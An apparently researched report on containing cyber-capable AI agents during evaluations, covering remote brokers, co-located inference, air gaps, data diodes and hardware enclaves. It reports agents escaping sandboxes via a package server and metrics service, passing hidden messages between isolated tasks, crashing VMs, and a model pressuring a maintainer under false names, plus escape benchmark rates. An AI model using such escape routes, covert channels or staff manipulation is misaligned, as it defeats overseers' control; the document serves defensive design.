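OpenAI acknowledges that even several layers of isolation may not contain a more capable model. A restricted remote link still leaves four classes of escape route.

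The first is that the broker itself may have flaws, and it occupies much the same position as OpenAI's package server did. But a broker can be much simpler, and so easier to review, because it supports only one kind of request. An evaluator can also limit the damage by giving the broker a key with a low spending limit and having the outer network layer block everything except the model's API. An agent that took over the broker could then misuse the evaluator's account but would not have general internet access.

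The evaluator has less control over the serving software. Even a broker that refuses images and other media could pass on a well-formed request that exploits a flaw like those in vLLM. The evaluator therefore depends on the developer to patch its servers and isolate them from the weights of other models and from the internet. A successful attack on the serving software would be worse than one on the broker, because the agent would gain access to the server running the model.

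*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts think standard network restrictions may no longer be enough for testing models with the strongest cyber skills, and suggest that these tests may need a fully closed environment. Their main evidence is the July attack, in which the agents got out through a package server. A test environment connected only to an inference server would not have that route, so the attack is only indirect evidence against this design, though an inference server could have similar flaws.

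Permitted messages can also carry information that the evaluator did not mean to send. Checking a request's format cannot distinguish useful command output from a hidden message. For instance, after OpenAI restricted the package server in early July, agents began writing messages to each other in its folder names.

A single fixed destination limits who can receive messages from the agent. The developer's server still receives the data, so this design can't keep an evaluator's test material secret from the developer. Runs could also pass messages to each other if the server keeps something that another run can read, such as a stored response or an uploaded file. This is another reason for the broker to refuse storage and upload requests. OpenAI says its red-teaming agents' findings included communication across isolated tasks and new paths to the internet.

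Misconfiguration is the class with the most public evidence. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations of pre-release models and found that models had made use of various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. The September escape at OpenAI went through a misconfigured DNS resolver. A sandbox on a restricted link can do without DNS, because the only machine it might need to contact is the broker, which can have a fixed address.

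## Running the model and the tools in one sealed network

Co-located inference puts the inference server in the same sealed network as the sandbox. All 100,000 requests in the worked case then travel between machines in one facility, and none needs a route to the outside. An agent that exploited a flaw in the broker or the serving software would still be on a network without an internet connection. But only the barriers between neighboring machines would separate it from the model weights, so it would be closer to them than an outside evaluator's agent normally is.

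The strictest version is an air gap, in which no cable or wireless link connects the network to any other. Many networks that people call sealed or offline keep a few connections for maintenance, so they are not air-gapped.

### Moving the tasks or moving the weights

When an outsider tests a closed model, the tasks and the weights start out in different organizations, and one of them has to move.

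If the evaluator takes its tasks to the developer's facility, the weights stay where they are and the developer supplies the accelerators. But the developer could read the test material and might train a later model on it. A hardware enclave can prevent this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which an enclave at Google held both an outside institute's secret prompts and the weights of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

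Testing at the developer's facility also puts an agent with few safeguards near the developer's other systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the 956 secrets OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. A test network there must therefore be separate from the developer's research and product systems as well as from the internet.

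The alternative is to move the weights to the evaluator. At least one developer of closed models has let a commercial model run on another organization's isolated machine. In the best-known case, OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the US, for researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to share. Venado moved to a classified network in 2025, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that it was running OpenAI's o3.

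This deployment is a limited precedent for testing. According to NNSA (2025), the US agency that oversees the three laboratories, the model is there to speed up national security research, and the users are government scientists who want it to work. A nuclear weapons laboratory can also guard a computer far better than a nonprofit evaluator can. An evaluator without that security would probably have to offer the developer technical protection for the weights, such as an enclave.

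Open-weight models remove the problem of trust, but they are not the most capable models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a UK AISI estimate that they trail closed models in cyber capability by four to seven months. An evaluator could still use them to test a sealed setup before running closed models in it, because a setup that an open-weight model can escape will not hold the closed models available at the same time.

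A sandbox can still leak when the testers have the model's weights. Red Sky Alliance's *Are AI Tests, Safety Risks?*, a repost of a TechCrunch article from August 2026, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 found a leak in a sandbox run by Frontier Security, got onto the internet and accessed information on GitHub. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so it could in principle have been run locally, but the leak was in the sandbox and would have mattered wherever the model ran.

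In autumn 2026, developers also began to embed outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, because the behavior behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development and tests on a finished model could not have caught it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced such access for six METR staff. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Embedded assessors can work on early versions of a model without anyone moving its weights, which makes co-located tests easier to arrange. But these agreements concern what people may see and publish, and an assessor with a staff account could still be working on a system connected to outside networks.

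### What still crosses the boundary

A sealed network still needs inputs, and its operators need to get the results out. Unlike traffic over a remote link, most of these transfers can happen in batches before or after the runs, while no agent is active.

| What crosses | Direction | Size | How the operator can handle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | In, once per version of the model | 1 TB for a trillion parameters at one byte each | Bring them in encrypted, check them against a published fingerprint, and wipe every copy afterwards |
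| Tasks | In, before the runs | Small, unless they include an archive of web pages | Install all packages and reference data beforehand, and keep the answers off the sandbox machines |
| Software updates | In, on a schedule | Usually a few GB | Verify signatures and try the update on a copy of the network first |
| Results | Out, during or after the runs | 10 GB of transcripts and logs in the worked case | Export plain text in one direction only, and open it on an isolated machine |
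| Administration | Both directions | Small | Work from consoles on site, with accounts that the sandbox machines cannot reach |

Weights are physically the easiest item to bring into the network. One terabyte of weights fits on a single drive, and a server reading at one gigabyte per second would load it in about 17 minutes. This portability also worries developers, because someone could walk out with the drive.

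Any update imported into the sealed network could carry malicious code, as two releases of the router LiteLLM did. But if updates are rare, the network will run software with known flaws, which a cyber-capable agent is good at finding.

Administration is the only item that requires traffic in both directions at all hours. If a run breaks at night, it stays broken until somebody goes to the site. Operators are therefore tempted to leave a connection open for remote login or monitoring. That connects the sealed network to the outside again, possibly with less scrutiny than the inference link used to get.

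### OpenAI's offline environments

OpenAI has come across the same difficulty on a large scale. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI described how it had rebuilt the environments in which it trains and evaluates its frontier models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that the models now search and browse a cached copy of the web, and that OpenAI intends to keep this rule until it has better safeguards. (Anthropic had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations two weeks earlier.)

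虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, describes how OpenAI saves and indexes a large number of real web pages. The search and browsing tools work on this collection. Models can still run code and operate a computer. The task determines which tools, files and services an agent may use, and agents meant to cooperate can share some resources.

Several layers then confine the agent:

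- A restricted container limits the files and processes that a program can touch.
- The container runs inside a micro-VM, and a hypervisor (the software that manages virtual machines) separates this from the physical server.
- Firewalls and access rules around the server limit where it can connect and which cloud services it can use, on the assumption that an agent may one day control the whole server.
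- Monitoring looks for forbidden activity, and staff can pause a run.

A commenter on the forum Hacker News asked why OpenAI didn't unplug the network cable. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI says the facility still needs some outside connections to collect performance metrics, record logs and manage logins, so it cannot yet disconnect completely. OpenAI's environments are therefore offline for the agent but not air-gapped.

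It is also unclear how far they are an example of co-located inference. 凤凰网's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026) places OpenAI's infrastructure outside the sandbox boundary, along with the live internet and other sandboxes. If "infrastructure" includes the inference servers, the model runs outside the agent's sandbox but presumably still within OpenAI's systems. Neither 虎嗅网 nor Constantin says where the inference servers are.

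#### What the attacking agents found

OpenAI tested the new defenses by having its strongest models, including a forthcoming cybersecurity version of GPT-6 Astra, try to break them. The tests used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents tried to reach the internet, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. They made progress on all three, with considerable help from the testers.

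| Class of finding | What the agents achieved | What the testers gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-machine escape | Some combined several flaws to get out of micro-VMs | Time and a very large token budget |
| Route to the internet | One reached outside addresses through a metrics service that the firewall allowed | Full control of the server from the start, plus source code, configuration and documents on known flaws |
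| Channel between isolated tasks | Some exchanged test messages by way of shared hardware or shared services | In most tests, the direction of the channel or a ready-made code for the messages |

The second finding matters most to anyone planning a sealed network, because it shows that one of the connections OpenAI kept for maintenance could serve as a way out, much as the package server did in July. OpenAI ran this test on a purpose-built copy and began with the sandbox already broken and the monitoring already bypassed, so the test does not measure how often an agent would get that far.

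凤凰网 points out that the channels between tasks were mostly slow and hard to use. In one test, however, agents given only a broad list of weaknesses worked out both the channel and the code themselves. A slow channel is impractical for stealing a terabyte of weights, but an agent can use it to pass on the answer to a task or a warning about how the scoring works. In July, agents used their message board for such messages.

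One Hacker News commenter complained that OpenAI had handed over all the tools in this exercise and then pretended to be surprised. Another replied that a test of defenses ought to favor the attacker. The second view seems right for judging a single layer, since an outer layer is meant to hold after the inner ones have failed. However, the results don't predict what agents will do on ordinary tasks.

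OpenAI fixed the flaws, sent patches to the Linux kernel and to several open-source projects that isolate programs (Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker's Moby), and added monitoring for the hidden channels. According to Constantin, the agents found no easy way to escape that OpenAI's monitors would miss, but OpenAI expects future models to find flaws it does not know about.

### How strong the sandbox wall is

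When the model and the tools run in the same network, an agent that escapes its sandbox may be one machine away from the model's weights. This makes it harder to protect infrastructure and model weights, which an account of a conference talk on sandboxes describes as the main security goal for research sandboxes (AI Engineer, 2026).

SandboxEscapeBench, the container-escape benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, gives the most systematic measurements of the first wall. Its tasks cover the container's settings, the software that runs the container and the kernel. An agent succeeds only if it retrieves text stored outside the container. Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a specialist would need. Tasks at the two easiest levels would take less than half an hour, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* puts the hardest at one to two hours.

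Every model had five attempts at each of the 18 tasks. The first group of models could use 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the later group 100 million, so the two groups' results in the table are not strictly comparable.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
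| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | About 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | About 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | About 84% |

The last four figures are calculated from the failure counts that Marchand and colleagues list, assuming each model made all 90 attempts. The paper also gives 56% for Opus 4.5 in a later section.

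These averages obscure how much better Mythos Preview did than GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Those two models each succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium-difficulty tasks and never at the two hardest levels. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once. In all 14 of its failures, the sandbox had stopped responding, usually because the agent's own attack had crashed it. A crash helps the defender because it ends the run and tends to attract attention.

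Escape attempts are also cheap. Many runs in the first round cost around a dollar. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so an evaluator who gives agents long runs, as many now do, also gives them a better chance of escape.

The benchmark overstates the danger because its authors planted the flaws and nobody was watching for intruders. It also understates the danger because it leaves out attacks on the hypervisor, signals through shared hardware and attempts to persuade the staff, and its tasks contain only known weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default. They also cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it.

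An AI agent may be able to escape even a virtual machine. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped an ordinary virtual machine three times. It did not escape Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine (micro-VM), but it did crash the computer. This was one engineer's informal test on one machine. The result fits the reasoning behind OpenAI's own choice, since The Stack reports that micro-VMs make escape substantially harder but don't rule it out.

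In a co-located test, the sandboxes should therefore run on separate physical machines from the inference server. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine reaches the physical server hosting it. If that server also runs the model, no further barrier protects the weights. Separate machines cost little, because 50 sandboxes with one processor core and half a gigabyte of memory each would fit on one ordinary server.

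### What an agent could still exploit

An escaped agent's next target would probably be the inference server, which has to accept requests from the scaffold. All the published flaws in serving engines apply here too. Whoever runs the server has to patch it, and somebody has to bring the patches into the sealed network. Keeping the scaffold outside the sandbox and putting a broker in front of the server both help, as they do with a remote link.

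Stealing the weights requires getting a copy out of the network as well as reaching them, and the seal helps prevent that second step. The only regular outward traffic is the results. At 10 GB per evaluation, it would take 100 evaluations to carry out a terabyte, even if the results contained nothing but weights. A remote link has a tighter limit, since its replies total 0.2 GB, so the operator of a sealed network should cap the size of the export and ask for an explanation if it grows. Numerical data that looks random would also stand out in a transcript that people read.

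The agent could still leak small secrets through the transcripts, as it could over a remote link, because it writes much of their content. It could also write a transcript that exploits a flaw in the programs that open it outside the network. This attack would be slow, and the agent could not correct its mistakes because it would get no reply.

Runs that share a physical server, a storage system or a prompt cache can signal each other without sending anything outside the network. The operator can give each run its own hardware, but that is expensive, and few evaluations need it. Resetting every machine between runs is cheaper and stops one run from leaving messages for a later one, but it does not prevent signals between runs that are active at the same time.

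The remaining route into or out of the sealed network is through staff, who bring in drives, read the output and decide whether to help when a stuck agent makes an odd request. An agent could try to manipulate them, since they are the only people it can reach. A rule against changing the network's settings because of something in a transcript would remove most of this risk.

### How much hardware the model needs

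Suppose the model has a trillion parameters and the server stores each one in 8 bits, or one byte. A common type of server holds eight accelerators, and some accelerators have 141 GB of memory each:

weights = 10¹² × 1 byte = 1,000 GB

one server = 8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

The weights fit, with 128 GB left over. But the server also needs working memory, mostly to store intermediate results for each conversation in progress. The amount varies widely between models. At an assumed 0.25 MB per token, an average history of 40,000 tokens takes up 10 GB, so one server could handle at most 12 runs at a time, and fewer once the software's own memory use is counted. A run with a history of 100,000 tokens would need 25 GB.

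Two servers have 2,256 GB of memory in total. After the model's weights are loaded, 1,256 GB is left as working memory. That is enough in principle for about 125 average runs, so an evaluator should plan for two servers. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters would need three servers for the weights alone.

Splitting the model across two servers also sends the engine's internal messages over a network, and researchers found most of the deserialization flaws in that messaging. The two servers should therefore have a private connection that no sandbox machine can reach.

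### What it costs to keep the servers waiting

Rented accelerators cost the same whether they are working or idle. If r is the hourly price of one accelerator and H the number of hours for which the evaluator reserves the two servers, then

cost = 16 × r × H

At ten seconds per turn, the 100,000 turns in the worked case take about 278 hours, which the evaluator can divide by the number of runs in progress at once. The table uses $3 for r, a round number for illustration, like the token prices used for the remote link.

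| Use of the two servers | Hours reserved | Total | Per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs at once, servers released at the end | 5.6 | $267 | $0.53 |
| 10 runs at once | 28 | $1,333 | $2.67 |
| One run at a time | 278 | $13,333 | $26.67 |
| 50 runs at once, servers reserved for 30 days | 720 | $34,560 | $69.12 |

The same replies cost $5,050 over the remote link with caching. A co-located test would be cheaper if the evaluator kept the servers for less than about 105 hours, or a little over four days. At $6 an hour, the break-even point would be half that. Someone who reserves the servers for a month would have to run about seven evaluations of this size to match the remote price, and the servers would still be busy only 5% of the time.

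The first row is optimistic. It assumes that two servers can handle five requests per second without slowing down, and that everything works on the first attempt. It also omits the sandbox machines, the staff, and any model that monitors the agents. A monitoring model would have to run inside the network too, and might need its own accelerators.

Hourly rental is also hard to combine with an air gap. A server in a commercial cloud stays connected to the provider's management network, so its isolation depends on configuration, which is what failed in Irregular's environments. An evaluator who wants a physical gap has to buy the machines or lease them for months, in which case the last row of the table is more accurate than the first. A developer that tests in its own facility can use idle accelerators for other work, provided it wipes them between uses.

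Many independent evaluators could not easily pay for a sealed network with its own inference. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapidly rising compute costs are already straining the researchers who evaluate frontier models. If every dangerous test had to run on such a network, most of the testing would probably be left to developers and governments.

### The argument over air gaps

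After the incidents of summer 2026, several security researchers argued for much stricter isolation. Stella Biderman, head of the research nonprofit EleutherAI, told TechCrunch that anyone who builds such models should do it "on an air-gapped network". Heather Ceylan, chief information security officer at the software company Box, wanted evaluators to remove every route from the sandbox to the internet and to other sensitive systems. Biderman and Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI think companies know how to build safer test environments but have little incentive to pay for them until something goes wrong.

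According to Semafor, the evaluator Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests and will not restore it until it has a new process for containing them.

The usual objection to a sealed environment is that a model may do less inside it than it could outside. The TechCrunch article that Red Sky Alliance reposted warns that researchers who restrict a model too tightly might miss a dangerous capability before release, which could be at least as harmful as an escape. Morris's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* adds that harder evaluations create more opportunities for configuration mistakes, so realism and safety become harder to combine as models improve.

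Both sides are mostly arguing about internet access, which is a separate matter from where the model runs. A restricted remote link also removes internet access, and it reduces realism exactly as much as co-located inference does. Co-location also protects against an escape through the inference link itself, but no public account describes an agent escaping that way. This extra benefit is therefore speculative so far, while co-location certainly adds hardware costs and puts the agent closer to the model's weights. This assessment would change if an agent broke into a serving engine from a sandbox.

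The loss of realism is also smaller for some tests than for others. Tasks such as compiling code or attacking a simulated network can run offline once the right tools are installed. Web research can use saved pages, as at OpenAI, but these cannot accept an order or a comment. When a task requires the agent to change something, evaluators can host working imitations of websites. 虎嗅网 gives the example of WebArena, a research project with its own shopping site, forum and code-sharing platform, which checks whether the agent created the repository it was asked for.

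Behavior toward other people is the hardest thing to reproduce. UK AISI learned that Claude Mythos 5 would pressure a maintainer under false names, and it could learn this only because the model had a real maintainer to write to. On a sealed network, the evaluators would have had to anticipate this behavior and simulate someone for the agent to deceive.

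## One-way data diodes

A sealed network still has to take in weights and tasks and send out results, and any connection left open for this can also carry traffic in the wrong direction. A data diode is hardware that passes data in only one direction. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use diodes around classified networks, and nuclear power plants use them to protect control systems.

A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but it does so in software, which an intruder or a careless administrator can change. A misconfiguration cannot restore two-way traffic through a diode, according to *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies. This matters for AI testing because a misconfiguration left Irregular's test environments connected to the internet.

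### How a diode works

An optical diode has a light source on the sending side, a light sensor on the receiving side, and nothing that could send light back. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70. They used two converters, which translate between copper network cable and optical fiber, and a splitter that divides the light from the sender. Half the light goes to the receiver, and the other half returns to the sender's input because the sender's converter works only when it detects a signal. They covered the receiver's unused transmitter with electrical tape.

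Most internet software cannot use such a link directly. TCP, the protocol beneath most web traffic, needs messages to travel in both directions to open a connection and acknowledge data. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes the usual solution, a proxy on each side of the diode. The sending proxy completes the opening exchange and acknowledges the data itself, then repackages the data and sends it across. The receiving proxy delivers the data to the destination over a new connection, and nothing from the destination goes back over the diode.

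The sender gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it has to send extra data in case some is lost. It can send everything twice or use forward error correction, which adds repair data that the receiver can use to reconstruct missing pieces. Story and den Besten compared several free programs by sending one gigabit (125 MB) 10,000 times with each configuration.

| Program | Protection against losses | Successful transfers | Average time |
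|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| lidi, default setting | 2% repair data | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Everything sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |

In the detailed measurements, almost all the lost data had crossed the fiber safely. The receiving program was too slow to collect it, so the receiving computer's buffer overflowed and several packets in a row were lost. Sending a second copy of the data therefore helps most if it follows the first after a delay. Sending more slowly did not always help, and with some settings it made transfers less reliable.

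Even 10,000 successes in a row do not guarantee that a very large file will arrive intact. One terabyte of weights is 8,000 transfers of this size. With no failures in 10,000 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be 3 in 10,000, which would mean two or three damaged pieces per terabyte. An operator should therefore split the file, check the fingerprint of each piece on arrival and have the damaged ones sent again. Somebody has to tell the sending side which pieces to resend by another route, such as telephone, because the diode can't carry messages back.

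### Prices and data rates

Commercial diodes cost far more than $70, though the published prices are old. The Hague Security Delta's *Understanding the Strategic and Technical Significance of Technology for Security* (2021), a Dutch report on diodes, gives €15,000 for Fox-IT's cheapest certified configuration. It also gives a range of €30,000 to €150,000 for Owl Cyber Defense, another maker, taken from a 2012 article. The higher price presumably pays for certification, software and support. It may not buy better reliability; according to Story and den Besten, vendors publish no figures that would allow a comparison.

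The price is not prohibitive for an evaluator who already needs a sealed network. Fox-IT's figure is about half of what the two inference servers in the worked case would cost per month.

Speed is rarely a problem either. OPSWAT (2021), which sells diodes, lists versions of one product with speeds from 50 Mbit/s to 10 Gbit/s. The table shows how long the two main transfers in the worked case would take.

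| Rate | 10 GB of transcripts | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 Mbit/s | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s with lidi and 50% repair data, as measured | 129 seconds | 3.6 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s, full rate | 80 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s, full rate | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |

### Why an agent cannot run over one diode

Suppose the sandbox and scaffold are on one side of a diode and the model is on the other. If the diode points towards the model, the scaffold can send its first request, but the reply cannot return, so the agent never gets its first tool call. If the diode points towards the scaffold, the model's text can arrive, but the commands' output never reaches the model. The model could at best write a fixed list of commands in advance, but it would then no longer be working as an agent. The worked case needs 100,000 messages in each direction.

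A proxy can produce acknowledgements because their content is predictable, but it cannot produce the model's reply, which is the information the scaffold lacks.

### Two diodes and the checks between them

Adding a second diode in the opposite direction restores two-way communication. High-security networks also use one-way devices for two-way services. According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks*, the US government's "Raise the Bar" guidelines require any traffic to or from a high-threat network, such as the internet, to cross a hardware-enforced one-way device.

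Separate inbound and outbound paths make it much harder for an attacker to use the same path to launch an attack and bring information out, according to the security manual of GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency. The operator can also put a different check on each path. But the two diodes together form a two-way channel that an agent could use to leak data or attack the other side unless the checks stop it.

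The NCSC says in its guidance that a diode "solely ensures data directionality", and it does not accept a diode followed by ordinary software as a full solution for moving untrusted content into a trusted network. The software that makes the content safe has to parse it first, and the parser may have a flaw. The NCSC therefore expects hardware to verify the content's structure before any software on the trusted side handles it.

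Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes a commercial product in which software extracts the information from a file and writes it into a very simple format. Hardware verifies that format, and software then builds a new file from the verified information, so the original file and anything hidden in its structure are not passed on.

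Such checks are strongest when they permit only a narrow range of content. Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* describes a system for browsing a less secure network from a more secure one. The system lets only authorized keyboard and mouse commands leave the more secure network and only verified bitmap images enter it.

An inference link could use part of this approach. Hardware could check that each request contains only plain text in the expected fields and stays below a maximum length. This would block malformed requests and media files, which some published attacks on serving engines rely on. Like the broker's checks on a remote link, it would do little to prevent leaks, because a password can fit the permitted format.

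There is too much text for people to review it instead. At one minute each, reading the 100,000 requests would take about 1,667 hours, or 42 forty-hour weeks, not counting the replies. These reviews would lengthen a 200-turn run from 33 minutes to almost four hours. A minute is also too short, because the 3 KB of new tool output is about 500 words, which takes around two minutes to read. A reviewer would still need software to confirm that the other 157 KB of an average request had not changed.

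*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states, proposes a more practical way to review incoming data. Software screens everything, and people review all or a sample of what it quarantines. If the software flagged 1% of the requests in the worked case, the reviewers would need about 17 hours. However, they would see only what the software had caught, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting content designed to attack AI systems is still an open research problem.

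Official advice has also moved from single boundary devices to end-to-end pipelines of checks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is retiring its older patterns for importing and exporting data. The new guidance treats each data flow as such a pipeline, including calls to an API in another environment. An evaluator who wanted to put two diodes on an inference link would thus have to design and justify the whole path, which would be harder than buying the diodes.

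### Results out and weights in

A single diode is much more useful for the transfers that need no reply. The direction determines what it protects.

| | Inward only | Outward only |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable traffic | Weights, tasks, software updates | Transcripts, logs, performance metrics |
| What the hardware blocks on this link | All leaks | All incoming commands and files |
| What can still go wrong | A harmful file enters | Secrets or weights leave |
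| What an escaped agent could do with the link | Receive data but send none | Send data but get no reply |

Story and den Besten relate these two directions to formal security models. Under the Bell–LaPadula model, secrets remain safe even on a compromised system if no information can leave it. Under the Biba model, an untrusted system cannot compromise a trusted one that receives nothing from it. Each guarantee covers the whole network only if the diode is the network's only connection. An evaluation network with an inward diode still has to release its results, so the secrecy guarantee cannot hold completely.

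An outward diode could carry metrics and logs, two of the reasons OpenAI could not fully disconnect its offline environments. Staff elsewhere could then watch a run live. An agent that abused the link, as one did with a metrics service in OpenAI's tests, could send data out but receive nothing back. Logins need two-way traffic, so administrators would have to work on site. A command to stop the run could not enter through this diode either, so a person or an automatic monitor inside the network must be able to stop it.

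However, a fast outward diode does little to protect the weights. A link that carries out 10 GB of transcripts in 80 seconds could also carry out a terabyte in 2.2 hours. The evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing a slower link. If the 500 runs take 5.6 hours, as they do with 50 runs at once, 4 Mbit/s is enough to export the transcripts as the runs produce them. At that rate, a terabyte would take about 23 days.

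Model weights can be brought in through an inward diode or on an encrypted drive. A developer that delivers one model for one evaluation gains little from a diode, since somebody can carry the drive in and load it. A diode makes more sense if new versions, packages and reference data arrive every week. If an outward diode is also in place, the operator should disconnect the inward one while agents are running. Otherwise, an outside machine connected to both could pass messages from one to the other and create the two-way channel the diodes were meant to prevent.

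### Ways around a diode

The Hague Security Delta knew of no reported case of anyone bypassing or exploiting a diode. This is modest evidence that diodes are secure, because relatively few organizations use them and those that do rarely publicize break-ins. The lack of reports could also mean that attackers found it easier to use another route than to defeat the diode.

Some of the remaining attack routes send data in the direction the diode allows. Harmful content can enter through an inward diode, and an agent can hide a secret in transcripts that leave through an outward one. The software that receives the data may also have flaws. A certification document for one OPSWAT diode shows that the units on both sides run Linux, with a web interface and a configuration database that are outside the certified part (OPSWAT, 2024). An attack on the receiving unit could succeed even if the attacker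 gets no response through the diode. With an outward diode, that unit is outside the sealed network, so it should not have its own internet access.

Removable media bypass the diode. The Hague Security Delta notes that the Stuxnet malware got into Iran's isolated nuclear facility at Natanz on an infected USB drive. An evaluator who installs a diode to replace hand-carried drives should therefore also disable the USB ports, or staff may go back to drives whenever the diode is inconvenient.

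A diode's management ports are easy to overlook. ST Engineering's specification for one diode lists a management port in addition to the data port. If an administrator connects the management ports on both sides to the same office network, traffic can flow both ways around the diode, even though the fiber still carries data only one way.

A forgotten link also makes a diode useless. In their experiment, Story and den Besten also joined the two computers with an ordinary network cable, to automate the tests, and connected both to the campus network. This was sensible in a laboratory where nothing needed protecting, but a similar cable left in place after a real system was installed would let data bypass the diode. The operator should therefore check every cable and wireless device in the facility.

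### Proposals for AI systems

No AI evaluation is publicly known to use a data diode, though classified or private projects may use one. Owl Cyber Defense advertises high-speed diodes for moving AI training data, but this is a one-way bulk transfer that involves no agent.

The clearest proposal for using diodes in evaluations comes from a vendor, OPSWAT. In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta argues that diodes would have blocked the July attack at every stage. In this design, the agents work in an isolated zone with an internal package server, which receives approved packages through an inward diode.

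An inward diode would have closed the route the agents used. OpenAI's package server had to fetch files from the internet on request, whereas a server behind an inward diode can hold only what someone has already sent. But the agents would still have shared the server and could have used it as a message board. Dutta places the model inside the zone but does not explain where its inference server would be. If the inference server is outside, the agent loop needs a path in each direction. If it is inside, the design is co-located inference, and an evaluator could get the same isolation by loading the packages from a drive.

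Thiergart and colleagues build on security controls from the US standards institute NIST, which mention hardware that enforces one-way flows as one option. For the network that holds the weights, they instead require a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. Anything too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A model's experiments run outside this inner network, so the inference link crosses that network's boundary in both directions.

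A speed limit can allow this because replies are so much smaller than weights. With 50 runs at once, the worked case produces 0.2 GB of replies in about 20,000 seconds:

average rate = 0.2 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 20,000 s = 80 kbit/s

A limit of 100 kbit/s would leave room for this traffic, though simultaneous replies might have to wait briefly. At that speed, copying a terabyte would take about two and a half years. According to the draft, which does not give a figure for the limit, the method works only while the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave.

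Unlike a diode installed in the right direction, the limit does not stop a password from leaving or a harmful request from entering. The draft does not yet include measures specific to misaligned models, though later versions are expected to add them. In an agent evaluation, the limit's main advantage over a diode is that the agent can still run.

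## Hardware enclaves and attested inference

Diodes and speed limits control what crosses a network's boundary, but whoever owns the machines inside can still read everything on them. This is a problem when a developer must run its model on an evaluator's hardware, or an evaluator must send secret tasks to the developer's hardware. A hardware enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, and recent NVIDIA accelerators extend the protection to the chips that run the model.

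### From start-up to an encrypted session

An outsider can rely on an enclave only after confirming that it is genuine and runs the right software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a general design for this, and Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe one for AI evaluations. (Pattern Labs is now Irregular, the company whose test environments gave Claude models internet access by mistake.) The two designs follow roughly the same steps:

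1. The processor starts the enclave with a new memory-encryption key that no software can read. As the software loads, from the firmware up to the application, each layer computes a fingerprint of the next before handing over control. These fingerprints make up the enclave's measurement.
2. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the enclave holds the private key that decrypts it. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the public key. This report is the attestation.
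3. The verifier, for instance a developer about to send its weights, checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer and that the measurement matches the expected software. The report must also contain a random number that the verifier has just supplied, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. If everything matches, the developer's key server encrypts the decryption key for the weights with the enclave's public key and sends it. The weights themselves can sit in ordinary storage in encrypted form.
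5. The evaluator runs the same check and encrypts its prompts so that only the enclave can read them. The operating system and any proxies along the way handle only encrypted data, and the replies come back in the same way.

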